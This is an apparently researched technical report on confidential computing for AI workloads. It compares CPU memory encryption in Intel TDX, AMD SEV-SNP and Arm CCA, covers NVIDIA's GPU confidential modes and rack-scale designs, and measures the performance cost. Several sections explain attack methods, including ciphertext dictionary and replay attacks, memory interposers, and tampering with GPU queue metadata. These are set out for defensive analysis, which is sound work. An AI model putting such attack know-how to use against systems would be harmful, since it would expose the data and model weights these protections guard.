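Intel relies on its TDX module for much of the protection against the machine's operator. The module runs in a separate processor mode and occupies reserved memory that no other software can access.

According to *Intel TDX Demystified*, the hypervisor chooses an unused key number for each new virtual machine, and the TDX module has the processor generate a random key for that number. The key stays inside the processor, so neither the hypervisor nor the module can read it. The processor puts the key number into the upper bits of each memory address. Software outside the protected mode gets a page fault if it tries to use a number reserved for confidential virtual machines, according to Intel's white paper on TDX.

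Each confidential virtual machine has two sets of page tables. The hypervisor manages the set for shared memory, but only the TDX module can change the secure page tables, which cover private memory. To give a virtual machine more private memory, the hypervisor must send a request to the module, which checks its records to make sure the page does not already belong to another virtual machine or another address. The virtual machine must then accept the page before using it. AMD's design lets the hypervisor edit the page tables and then checks the result, whereas Intel's prevents the hypervisor from editing the private ones.

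The hardware also keeps an ownership bit for each 64-byte line of memory. A write with a confidential virtual machine's key sets the bit, and a write with an ordinary key clears it. If the hypervisor reads a line with the bit set, it gets a fixed pattern, such as all zeros, instead of the ciphertext. According to Intel's (2026) technical paper on memory protection, the hardware does not check the bit when software overwrites a whole line. The hypervisor can therefore destroy the data, but doing so clears the bit, and the virtual machine's next read of that line fails.

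| What the hypervisor tries | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Read a private page | It gets ciphertext, which newer processors can also hide | It gets a fixed pattern |
| Write to a private page | The hardware blocks the write | The write destroys data, and the virtual machine stops when it next reads them |
| Move a private page | The virtual machine gets an exception | The TDX module controls the change |
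| Refuse to run the virtual machine | It succeeds | It succeeds |

Both designs replace trust in the operator's software with trust in the chipmaker's. A serious bug in the Secure Processor's firmware or in the TDX module could undermine every confidential virtual machine on the server.

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) has elements of both. It divides a machine into four "worlds", with confidential virtual machines in one and the hypervisor in another. A table records which world each page of memory belongs to, and only a trusted program called the Monitor can change it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a way to certify which organisation manages a machine. Its tests of CCA used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

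### Equal data, equal ciphertext

Intel's servers and AMD's newer ones encrypt memory with AES-XTS, a form of the Advanced Encryption Standard, and AMD's first SEV-SNP processors can use a close relative. AES turns each 16-byte block of data into a 16-byte block of ciphertext. If it treated every block in the same way, an attacker could copy the ciphertext from one address to another, where it would decrypt correctly. AES-XTS prevents this by mixing in a "tweak", a value that the hardware calculates from the physical address:

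ciphertext = E(data ⊕ T) ⊕ T

E is AES encryption with the virtual machine's key, T is the tweak, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit.

A toy version uses ordinary addition and keeps only the last two digits of each result. Let E(x) = 37x + 11, and let the tweak be 20 at address A and 53 at address B. A hospital's virtual machine stores 0 for a negative test and 1 for a positive one. To store 0 at address A, the processor adds the tweak to get 20, applies E to get 751, which becomes 51, and adds the tweak again to get 71. The next table shows the ciphertext when the software writes four patients' results to the same address in turn.

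| Patient | Result | Ciphertext at address A | Ciphertext at address B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 71 | 25 |
| 2 | 1 | 08 | 62 |
| 3 | 0 | 71 | 25 |
| 4 | 0 | 71 | 25 |

The two addresses give different ciphertexts, as intended. But anyone who watches address A can see that patients 1, 3 and 4 had the same result. An observer who also knows patient 1's result can work out the other three without learning the key.

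A real block has far more possible values, but software often uses only a few of them. Intel compares the weakness to a dictionary in which an observer gradually collects pairs of data and ciphertext for each address. Each 64-byte line has four blocks, each with its own dictionary. Software can protect a value by mixing in random data that change on every write, though this takes extra storage. If the random data stay the same, they only make the dictionary larger. Data with few likely values are more exposed than model weights, which are probably a poor target because their blocks vary so much.

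The observer can also replay old ciphertext. If the value at address A is now 1, writing 71 back changes it to 0, and the memory controller cannot detect that this ciphertext is old. Access controls in TDX and SEV-SNP stop the hypervisor from doing this, but they do not cover a device attached to the memory itself. Sakurai identifies this repeatable encryption as a common root cause of the physical attacks published in 2025.

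### Why servers gave up protection against replay

The original SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness. Its encryption engine kept a counter for each piece of protected memory, and every write increased the counter and changed the tweak. Writing the same data twice therefore gave different ciphertexts. The engine also stored a check value with the data to detect any change.

An attacker could still try to restore old data together with its old counter and check value. To prevent this, the engine protected the counters with a tree of further counters, whose top level stayed inside the processor, where the attacker could not change it. Old data would then fail to match a counter higher in the tree, so the processor would accept only the latest version, a property called freshness.

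The tree did not suit large servers. According to Johnson and colleagues, each additional level allows the engine to protect eight times as much memory. An Intel support page lists up to 512 GB of protected memory for each of its newer server processors, 4,096 times the original 128 MB. Protecting that much would have required either four more levels (8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096), with more counters to fetch from memory, or 4,096 times as many counters on the chip. The tree also took up memory, and studies had already found that it slowed applications that used a lot of protected memory.

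Intel therefore dropped the tree from its server version of SGX and used AES-XTS, which adds only a small delay to each memory access. It kept the protection against software attacks by other means. One danger is an alias, a second address that leads to the same physical memory and so bypasses the access controls. The ownership bit detects an alias from ordinary memory into protected memory. Hardware cannot detect two aliases that both lie within protected memory, so trusted firmware checks for them during start-up.

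Intel later added an optional "cryptographic integrity" mode for both SGX and TDX. It stores a 28-bit check value with each line of memory, so a random change has about a 1 in 268 million chance of going unnoticed. The check value goes into the spare memory used for error correction, which avoids extra memory traffic but leaves less room for correcting hardware faults. The mode has no counter, so an attacker with physical access can restore an old line with its old check value, and the two will match.

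All these versions are meant to stop software from reading, changing or replaying protected data. They differ against an attacker with physical access to the memory:

| Physical attack | Original SGX | Server SGX and TDX without the integrity mode | Server SGX and TDX with the integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Protected | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| Changing data | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
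| Replaying old data | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

"Partly protected" against reading means that the encryption protects the data from an attacker who sees the ciphertext only once, as in a cold boot attack, but not from one who watches the ciphertext change.

### What the vendors promise

AMD's white paper treats the chip, the Secure Processor and the virtual machine itself as trusted. It assumes that everything else, including the hypervisor, the host's start-up firmware, attached devices and other virtual machines, is malicious and may be working together. An early edition of Intel's TDX white paper has a similar list of trusted components: the processor, the TDX module, some other Intel code and the enclave that signs attestation reports. The list excludes the host's software, the devices and the platform's administrators.

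Neither company promises availability, because the hypervisor must be able to stop any virtual machine. Otherwise, a malicious customer could take over the server.

The protections also exclude many side channels. A hypervisor can see which pages a virtual machine uses and when, even though it cannot read them. AMD's white paper leaves it to programmers to write sensitive code, such as encryption software, so that its memory accesses reveal nothing about the secrets it handles. Intel's technical paper says that one of Intel's protections, which stops software from reaching the same cached data through two key numbers, can make a cache side channel more precise. Researchers have also found software attacks that these exclusions do not cover.

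Excluding physical attacks is awkward for a customer who distrusts the cloud company. Asad and colleagues point out that SEV-SNP is designed to protect data from the company as operator of the hypervisor, but relies on the company not to tamper with the running hardware. Relying on this is reasonable when the attacker has stolen an administrator account, but much less so when the attacker has recruited a technician.

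AMD's white paper justified excluding live attacks on the memory connection by calling them very complex and resource-intensive. Researchers have since carried out such attacks with interposers. Intel says two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, are outside the scope of its memory encryption, so it does not plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. But it recommends the integrity mode as additional protection against attacks that create aliases, such as Battering RAM.

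AMD has begun to protect against some attacks that it previously excluded. Its current firmware checks for memory aliases at start-up, in response to an attack called BadRAM. Newer processors can also hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, which closes a side channel that researchers had used against earlier versions. They can also stop the hypervisor from monitoring a virtual machine through the processor's performance counters.

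These changes leave gaps for a physical attacker. A check at start-up cannot detect an alias created later, and hiding ciphertext in the memory controller does not hide it from an interposer between the controller and the memory. Customers also have to confirm that they are getting the new protections. The attestation report shows whether the alias check ran and whether ciphertext hiding is on, but it does not cover the protection for performance counters. A virtual machine's owner can prevent it from starting if ciphertext hiding is off.

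## How is that protection extended to GPUs and whole racks?

A confidential virtual machine protects data in the CPU's memory, but large AI models do most of their calculations on GPUs. AMD's and Intel's designs both keep attached devices out of a virtual machine's private memory by default. A disk or network card can handle data that the virtual machine has already encrypted, but a GPU needs unencrypted data for its calculations. The GPU therefore needs its own protected area, with an encrypted connection to the virtual machine.

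Researchers began proposing GPUs with this protection years before anyone sold one. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2018 design called Graviton, which its inventors could test only in emulation because NVIDIA's GPUs are proprietary. NVIDIA released the first commercial GPUs with this protection in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept the feature in the next generation, Blackwell. It works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, but existing applications can run unchanged.

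### Four engines inside the GPU

NVIDIA publishes overviews of its confidential mode but leaves many details undocumented. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed the design by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting the calls that its closed software made, and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. They tested one H100 in a server with AMD processors. Some of their account is inference, because the firmware inside the GPU is closed.

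They identified four engines that share the work:

| Engine | Main tasks in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts first and checks the GSP's firmware |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on keys with the virtual machine |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Sets up protected memory, produces attestation reports and wipes memory |
| Copy engine | Moves data in and out of protected memory, encrypting and decrypting them |

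The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, which loads it into unprotected memory at start-up. The host could alter the firmware there, but the FSP checks NVIDIA's signature before the firmware runs. It is less clear whether the FSP or SEC2 handles attestation, because an NVIDIA talk named the FSP and the company's patents name SEC2. The customer has to trust both engines anyway, so this makes little difference to security.

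In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory belongs to the Compute Protected Region, which the host cannot access. Once a compute engine has used this region, the hardware blocks that engine from all other memory. Otherwise, a program could copy secrets from protected memory to a place where the host can read them. Data can leave only through an engine that encrypts them. SEC2 can reset the GPU, deleting the session keys and wiping the memory before the host can see it again, so the next customer should find no leftover data.

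The host normally controls a GPU through registers, small storage locations that hold its settings and status. Confidential mode filters access to them. Gu and colleagues read the whole 16-megabyte register range in steps of four bytes, about 4.2 million reads, with the mode off and then on. With the mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero.

That figure overstates the filter's effect, because 80.25% of the reads had already returned errors with the mode off. The number of reads that returned an actual value is more informative, and it fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. NVIDIA has not documented what the remaining fields do, and the researchers want it to explain why the host needs them.

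The BMC is another way to reach the GPU. According to the NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), confidential mode limits the BMC to anonymous information about the card's health. The mode also disables a hardware debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. A separate developer mode keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. A customer who only looks for encrypted traffic could not tell the two modes apart, so the attestation check has to include the mode.

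### Why GPU memory is not encrypted

AMD and Intel encrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory, whereas NVIDIA protects the GPU's memory only with access controls. The model weights are stored there unencrypted, and the hardware blocks requests from outside.

An H100's high-bandwidth memory can be left unencrypted mainly because of where it is. A server's ordinary memory modules sit in slots, where an attacker can insert an interposer. The H100's memory is in the same package as the processor, under protective layers and with very dense connections. Gu and colleagues consider it difficult to open the package and probe those connections, and likely that the attempt would destroy the chip. NVIDIA does not promise protection against such attacks. Leaving the memory unencrypted also lets calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed.

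If a hypervisor gets past a CPU's access controls, it can still read only ciphertext, but on a GPU with this design it could read the unencrypted weights. Access controls also do not protect against Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory.

The argument about packaging does not apply to every GPU with a confidential mode. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 uses GDDR7 memory, whose chips sit on the circuit board next to the processor. An attacker would not have to open the processor's package to reach the connections between the memory and the processor.

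### One batch of data, from CPU to GPU

The encrypted connection starts with SPDM, the device protocol that the CPU side also uses to check the GPU's certificates. The GSP and the driver in the virtual machine agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it. The GSP and SEC2 use six each. The other 32 are divided among eight copy engines, each with separate keys for each direction and for the operating system and ordinary programs.

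Suppose the virtual machine has a batch of users' questions for the model. The batch then takes the following route:

1. The serving software puts the batch in the virtual machine's private memory, where neither the host nor the GPU can read it.
2. NVIDIA's software in the virtual machine encrypts the batch with a copy engine's key. It also calculates an authentication tag, a check value that no longer matches if someone alters the ciphertext.
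3. It writes the ciphertext and the tag to a staging buffer, an area of memory that the virtual machine deliberately leaves unprotected. NVIDIA calls this a bounce buffer.
4. The copy engine fetches both over PCIe.
5. The copy engine checks the tag. If the tag is correct, the engine puts the decrypted batch in protected GPU memory. If not, it reports an error.
6. The GPU runs the model on the batch.
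7. The copy engine encrypts the answers with the key for the other direction, and they return through another staging buffer.

The host can read only ciphertext from the staging buffer. Each message is encrypted with a new initialisation vector, a number that makes the same batch produce different ciphertext every time. The sender and the receiver each keep their own count of messages. If the host records message 41 and sends it again after message 42, the GPU tries to decrypt it as message 43. The tag does not match, so the GPU rejects the message.

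This connection therefore has the replay protection that Intel and AMD's server memory encryption lacks. Replay protection is much easier to provide here because messages on a channel arrive in order, so each end needs only one counter per direction instead of the tree of counters used by the original SGX.

Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA aims to protect against "basic physical attacks", including interposers on both PCIe and ordinary server memory. The encrypted GPU connection protects data crossing PCIe, but the data start out in the CPU's memory, where protection depends on AMD's or Intel's encryption. Neither company promises protection against an attacker who tampers with live memory traffic. The GPU connection cannot make up for this weakness, because the virtual machine's private memory holds the session keys as well as the data.

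### What the host can still learn

Gu and colleagues found six paths that data takes from the virtual machine to the GPU and examined each for leaks and possible tampering.

| Path | What it carries | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The driver's management requests | Encrypted contents, but readable and alterable queue metadata |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Data that the driver reads or writes in GPU memory | Encrypted contents, but large transfers take longer |
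| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | Encrypted reports, but the host can see a pointer move when one arrives |
| Unified memory | Data that move automatically between CPU and GPU memory | Unprotected queue data and signals on the channel that sets up the others |
| Memory wiping | Commands to erase freed memory | Signed but readable commands, and unprotected completion signals |
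| CUDA | The application's own programs and data | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The most serious exposure is probably in the commands to the GSP. The driver encrypts each command but leaves the queue metadata in plain text, including the pointers that show which command comes next. A malicious host can see when the driver sends commands. It could also change the pointers so that the GPU skips, repeats or reorders commands. The researchers recommend encrypting the metadata too.

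The timing leak is smaller. The team logged all 4,394 transfers through the GSP during the lifetime of one virtual machine and separately timed transfers of different sizes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer, so the host can estimate the size of a transfer it cannot read. NVIDIA could fix this by making all transfers take the same time or by adding random delays.

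When a GPU finishes a task, it sends the driver a completion signal, or semaphore. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so its signals to the driver are unprotected. A host cannot forge a command to wipe memory, because SEC2 checks the command's signature, but it could alter the completion signal that SEC2 sends back. The researchers describe this as a possible risk and do not report a working attack. They expect tampering on the channel that sets up unified memory to do no more than stop the service, which a malicious host can do anyway.

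The last path is the most important for model weights and users' questions because it carries most of them. Applications load their data through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs. The team saw the CUDA software fetch encryption keys for the copy engines and SEC2, which suggests that it encrypts what it sends, but they could not examine how it protects its commands. The study found no leak of weights or questions, but could not rule one out on this path. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

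### From one GPU to eight

Each H100 in this study has 80 GB of memory, which can hold at most 80 billion parameters at one byte per parameter. Larger models need several GPUs connected by NVLink. NVIDIA's three confidential modes differ in how they handle NVLink.

| | Single GPU | Protected PCIe (Hopper) | Multi-GPU mode (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | 1 | All 8 in the server | Up to 8 |
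| Connection between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink | Not used | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Can several customers share the server's GPUs? | Yes | No | Yes |

Protected PCIe gives one customer all eight GPUs instead of encrypting NVLink, so no other customer's software can use the same connections. But somebody who can tap NVLink or the switches could still read the intermediate results. This approach also wastes six GPUs when a customer needs only two.

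Blackwell's multi-GPU mode encrypts NVLink traffic, and several customers can use parts of the same server. Eight B300 GPUs have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion parameters fits in one confidential virtual machine. NVLink encryption ends at the edge of the NVLink network (the fabric), so data sent to other machines through network cards need separate protection.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, describe what they believe is the first public test of this mode on the B300. They work at Phala, a company with a commercial interest in confidential computing. The server offered 15 fixed groupings: one of eight GPUs, two of four GPUs, four of two GPUs and eight single GPUs. A customer who needs three GPUs must take four.

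In their tests, two GPUs in one confidential virtual machine exchanged data at 510 GB per second. Two customers could also use the server at the same time, each with two GPUs, and neither could see the other's GPUs. The driver reported that NVLink encryption was on, though this is weaker evidence than a recording of the traffic. The team had the server for a limited time and ran most tests once. Groups of four GPUs started correctly, but the team did not run calculations on them over NVLink, and a bug in the host's software prevented the test with eight GPUs.

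### Who controls the connections between GPUs?

The switches must be configured for each group of GPUs that belong together. On the B300, a program called Fabric Manager runs on the host and does this before the customer's virtual machine starts. It sets up each group and writes the routing tables that determine where NVLink traffic can go.

The customer can check the attestation reports from the CPU and GPUs, and whether confidential mode is on. The customer can also see from inside the virtual machine whether the fabric appears healthy and which GPUs it connects. But Yin and Wang point out that no attestation covers the Fabric Manager program, its configuration or the routing tables. The customer has to trust the operator for all three, although the system is meant to make that unnecessary.

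NVLink encryption should limit the damage. Gu and colleagues expected each pair of GPUs to need its own keys, and if Blackwell works this way, data sent to the wrong GPU would remain unreadable. A malicious operator could still interrupt the traffic or observe how much each GPU sends. Yin and Wang identify a missing guarantee but do not demonstrate an attack, so the gap is not a known way to steal weights. A customer with a single GPU on an ordinary PCIe card does not depend on this software.

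Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a separate virtual machine that customers can attest, and having the system sign the routing tables. The customer's key broker could then refuse to release the key if either was wrong. Someone would also have to publish reference values for the correct tables, which differ with every grouping.

### Direct access to private memory

The staging buffer adds work to every transfer. Programmers also have to decide which data to encrypt before putting them in the buffer, and the exposed queue metadata show that some can be left unencrypted. Newer hardware can avoid the buffer by letting the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly.

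This requires two industry standards in addition to SPDM. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a virtual machine accepts a device and how the device leaves again. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. An earlier version of Gu and colleagues' study outlines the process:

1. A trusted component on the CPU side, such as Intel's TDX module, authenticates the GPU and checks its measurements.
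2. The component passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which decides whether to accept the GPU.
3. If the virtual machine accepts it, the GPU can read and write private memory. Hardware on the CPU side checks each access, so that the GPU reaches only memory belonging to its own virtual machine.
4. The two ends of the PCIe link encrypt everything that passes between them.

If the GPU can access the virtual machine's private memory directly, queues could stay there, hidden from the host. But the virtual machine then has to trust the GPU more, because a GPU with malicious firmware might read other data in the virtual machine, including keys unrelated to the model. With a staging buffer, such a GPU can read only what the virtual machine sends it.

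The CPU, GPU, firmware and drivers must all support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between the CPU and GPU must pass on the encrypted traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur are inconsistent about whether this combination was available in August 2025. They list it as an option for Blackwell GPUs with compatible parts, but elsewhere describe it as a future feature. In May 2026, Yin and Wang wrote that it had not yet reached mainstream software. Most confidential GPUs in use then probably still used staging buffers.

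### Vera Rubin and the whole rack

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, published in July 2026, still gives eight GPUs, a small part of a modern rack, as the limit for B200 and B300 servers. NVIDIA's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is meant to remove this limit.

NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* describes one security domain that spans the rack's 72 Rubin GPUs, its 36 Vera CPUs and the connections between them. NVIDIA calls this the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. VentureBeat reports that the rack "encrypts every bus". This claim concerns data moving between chips and does not mean that data in GPU memory are encrypted.

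According to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, the rack also provides hardware attestation. The verifier must check that more than 100 processors, along with the switches, have acceptable firmware and belong to the same rack. Outdated firmware on one GPU could make the whole rack fail the check. To close the gap that Yin and Wang found, the evidence would also have to cover how the switches route traffic, since a genuine switch with approved firmware can still have the wrong routing table.

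The rack also changes who the customer relies on. In an H100 or B300 server, AMD or Intel makes the CPU and signs its attestation reports. In the Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA makes the CPUs, GPUs and switches, and NVIDIA also runs a service that checks attestation reports. A single manufacturer may make it easier to treat the rack as one machine, but a mistake or a stolen signing key at NVIDIA could affect every part of the rack.

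NVIDIA (2026) announced on 31 May that Vera Rubin was moving into full production, and an undated NVIDIA product page lists the NVL72 as "Available Now". It is less clear whether customers can already use all 72 GPUs in confidential mode. *Confidential AI Solutions* names Rubin as a supported platform but refers readers to a separate list for the exact configurations. Independent researchers would also need access to a rack to examine it as Gu and colleagues examined the H100.

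### Confidential bare metal

In a bare-metal service, the customer rents a whole server and runs its own operating system without the cloud company's hypervisor. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA introduced a confidential version on 21 October 2026. It is for developers of the most advanced models who want to use dedicated servers in other companies' data centres.

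NVIDIA says that the model's owner operates and verifies the environment, while the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. This removes the provider's hypervisor, otherwise the most obvious place from which to attack a virtual machine. But the owner also has to secure the entire server and keep its software up to date.

The provider still owns the building, has physical access to the server, and may have installed the firmware before the customer arrived. The protection therefore depends on attesting that firmware and on what the provider can still do through the baseboard management controller (BMC).

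### Accelerators from other companies

A company that runs the same model on several kinds of chip has to protect the weights on all of them. According to elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre in use.

AMD makes both CPUs and AI accelerators. Its SEV-TIO technology provides the CPU side of the direct-access design, allowing a confidential virtual machine to give a device access to its private memory. The accelerator must also support the design, so a customer cannot conclude from SEV-TIO on the CPU that a particular AMD accelerator has a confidential mode.

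Google and AWS design accelerators mainly for their own clouds. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a service that it says runs Gemini models on its TPU accelerators inside what it calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. AWS runs its Trainium accelerators in servers based on Nitro, a system that it says gives its staff no way to read customers' memory.

Google and AWS usually run the data centres that house the accelerators they design. A customer who rents an NVIDIA GPU can use NVIDIA's signature as evidence against a dishonest cloud operator. If Google or AWS signs an attestation report for its own accelerator in its own building, the report can still expose a rogue administrator or altered firmware, but it protects the customer much less if the company is dishonest or a government compels it to cooperate.

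## How much performance does confidential computing cost?

In recent tests, confidential computing slowed AI services by about 1% to 40%. GPUs calculate at almost full speed in confidential mode. Nearly all the slowdown comes from moving data and commands between the CPU and the GPU and, in larger systems, between GPUs. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on how the serving software organises this traffic.

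### Two studies of Blackwell GPUs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice on the same machine and disks, changing only the GPU's confidential mode and whether the virtual machine ran under Intel TDX. Yin and Wang made similar comparisons on the B300 and on the RTX PRO 6000, which has no NVLink.

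| | Asad and Grunseid | Yin and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Eight B200 | Eight B300; two RTX PRO 6000 |
| Calculation on the GPU | Almost no loss | 0.998 of normal speed |
| Serving a model, standard software | 30–40% loss | 13–27% loss |
| Serving a model, tuned software | 1–3% loss | About half of the loss or more recovered |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% longer | Not measured |

The studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because the 1–3% applies to software that Asad and Grunseid had adapted to confidential mode.

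Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in confidential computing, as does Yin and Wang's employer. Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests once, so they rely only on large differences. Asad and Grunseid repeated their main multi-GPU test five times in each mode, but many of their other figures come from single runs and could be off by about two percentage points.

### Why calculation is nearly free

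Yin and Wang measured a B300 GPU multiplying large matrices, the main operation in a language model. It performed 1,574 trillion operations per second in ordinary mode and 1,570 trillion in confidential mode. A chain of 96,000 multiplications that never involved the CPU took 0.1% longer in confidential mode. These results fit NVIDIA's design, which leaves the GPU's own memory unencrypted.

Copying data from the CPU to the GPU slowed from 55 to 11 GB per second, because the data have to pass through the encrypted staging buffer. Asad and Grunseid found that on the B200 only about one CPU core at a time encrypts data for each GPU, so extra threads do not help. Yin and Wang got up to 34 GB per second on the B300 by running several processes, each with its own secure channels.

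Answering a question moves little data between the CPU and GPU, because the weights are already in GPU memory. But the two communicate many times for every token, and confidential computing adds a fixed delay to each exchange. This delay takes up a larger share of the total time when the GPU is faster. The same serving software lost about 10% of its performance on the RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the faster B300.

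### Counting the launches

The CPU normally starts each GPU operation with a separate command, called a launch. In tests by Asad and Grunseid, each launch took 3.45 microseconds (µs) in ordinary mode and about 12 µs longer, 15.7 µs, in confidential mode, which encrypts commands.

A small test program imitates a language model producing one token for each of eight users. Each step runs five matrix multiplications in each of 36 layers and one more at the end, which makes 181 launches. At an extra 12 µs per launch, confidential mode should add about 2.2 milliseconds (ms) per step.

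| How the CPU starts the work | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate launches ("eager mode") | 2.644 ms | 6.358 ms | 2.41 |
| One CUDA graph | 2.500 ms | 2.589 ms | 1.04 |

The measured increase in eager mode was 3.7 ms, or about 20 µs per launch. At 12 µs per launch, the increase would be about 2.2 ms, and the paper does not explain the other 1.5 ms. It calls 12 µs "a floor". It also reports about 31 µs per launch when eight GPUs form one confidential group, but the test program ran on a single GPU. Multiplying the number of launches by 12 µs is therefore best treated as a low estimate.

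A CUDA graph records the whole sequence of operations in advance, so the CPU can start it with one command. With a CUDA graph, the added time fell to 0.09 ms, even though the GPU did the same calculations. Launching the operations separately must therefore have caused nearly all of the slowdown, whatever the exact delay per launch.

Real serving software rarely fits a whole step into one graph. vLLM, a widely used open-source program, splits the graph at every attention layer and still makes about 185 launches per step. When Asad and Grunseid ran a nine-billion-parameter model on vLLM, confidential computing added 2.28 ms to each step, close to the estimate of 12 µs per launch. Throughput with eight simultaneous requests fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. They expect the loss to shrink towards 15% with the larger batches used in real services, because each launch then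 handles work for more users.

### Waiting for small copies

Serving software usually saves time by having the CPU copy the previous token in the background while the GPU calculates the next one. In confidential mode, the CPU has to wait for the copy to finish, so the GPU runs out of work.

Asad and Grunseid saw this with Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on SGLang, another open-source serving program. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, a loss of 39%. The GPU was busy 57% of the time, down from 74%. A model whose design rules out this overlap lost only about 2% of its throughput.

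The fix is to have a separate worker thread do the copying so that the main program can continue. With this and a few other patches, a third model on a single GPU usually lost about 1% of its performance or less, and 6.5% in the worst case.

Yin and Wang traced the loss on the B300 to small copies as well. In one profile, 1,138 of them took an average of 1,389 µs each, compared with 32 µs in ordinary mode. Together they accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds by which confidential mode slowed the test. The team then turned off vLLM's overlapping, called asynchronous scheduling, with a single flag:

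| Scheduling | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous (the default) | 4,522 tokens per second | 3,550 tokens per second |
| Synchronous | 4,153 tokens per second | 4,104 tokens per second |

With the default setting, confidential mode reduces throughput by 972 tokens per second, and the flag recovers 554 of them, or 57%. If both modes use synchronous scheduling, confidential mode is only about 1% slower. But an operator without confidential computing would keep the faster default, and confidential mode with the flag is still 9% slower than that.

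The flag helped more when the service had to fetch an earlier conversation's saved state from CPU memory. Confidential mode raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 ms, and the flag cut it to 413 ms.

Yin and Wang also tried a worker thread. With 512 simultaneous requests, it raised confidential throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 in ordinary mode. This closed about half of the gap. Yin and Wang report recovering up to 92% of it, but that figure is the new throughput as a share of ordinary throughput. They lost access to the B300 before they could repeat the test.

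The two studies disagree about whether launches explain the loss. Yin and Wang concluded that they do not, because eager mode caused the same slowdown with and without confidential computing. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, eager mode made confidential computing much slower. NVIDIA also considers the delay in submitting work to the GPU "often the larger factor". The number of simultaneous requests may be one reason for the disagreement. Yin and Wang profiled 128, which keep the GPU busy for longer and give the CPU time to queue the next operations, whereas Asad and Grunseid's launch tests used eight.

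Confidential mode also turns off some of the GPU's timers, because they could reveal secrets through a side channel. Serving software uses these timers to choose the fastest version of each operation, so it can choose a slow version when they are off. The patches for SGLang use a different clock.

### Traffic between GPUs

A model that runs on several GPUs also pays for NVLink encryption. Asad and Grunseid measured its effect on four B200s:

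| Transfer over NVLink | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by a copy engine | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | 12% |
| Write by a copy engine | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | 11% |
| Read by the GPU's processing cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | 18% |
| Write by the GPU's processing cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | 18% |
| Combining results from all GPUs | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% |
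| Every GPU sending data to every other | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% |

The first four rows are presumably totals for all pairs of GPUs, since they are far higher than the 510 GB per second that Yin and Wang measured between two GPUs. The last two rows use NCCL, NVIDIA's software for communication between GPUs. The paper reports a 10% loss for both rows, but its bandwidth figures give about 16% and 13%. The slowdown is greater for very small messages, whose delay rises from 3.7 to 14.5 µs.

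The effect of this loss on the user depends on the share of time the GPUs spend communicating with each other. They exchange a lot of data while processing a question and much less for each token of the answer. On eight GPUs, a model with 229 billion parameters lost 14.4% of its throughput with 256-token answers and about 3% with 2,048-token answers.

The performance loss also depends on how the operator divides the model among GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across several GPUs, which must combine their results after each layer. Using four GPUs instead of eight for the same model halved the loss to 1.5% and kept 94% of the throughput. Another method puts different parts of the model, called experts, on different GPUs and avoids splitting the layers that process long inputs. As inputs grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the loss fell from 11% to 2% with this method but rose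 from 9% to 14.5% with tensor parallelism. The two tests used different models, which may explain part of the difference.

Training needs more communication because the GPUs exchange results throughout. One training step for a model with 41 billion parameters took 13.95 seconds in ordinary mode and 15.8 seconds in confidential mode, an increase of 13%. For a mixture-of-experts model, the increase was 11%. In a test with 8-bit numbers, confidential mode was 24% slower, which is above the paper's headline range of 10–13%.

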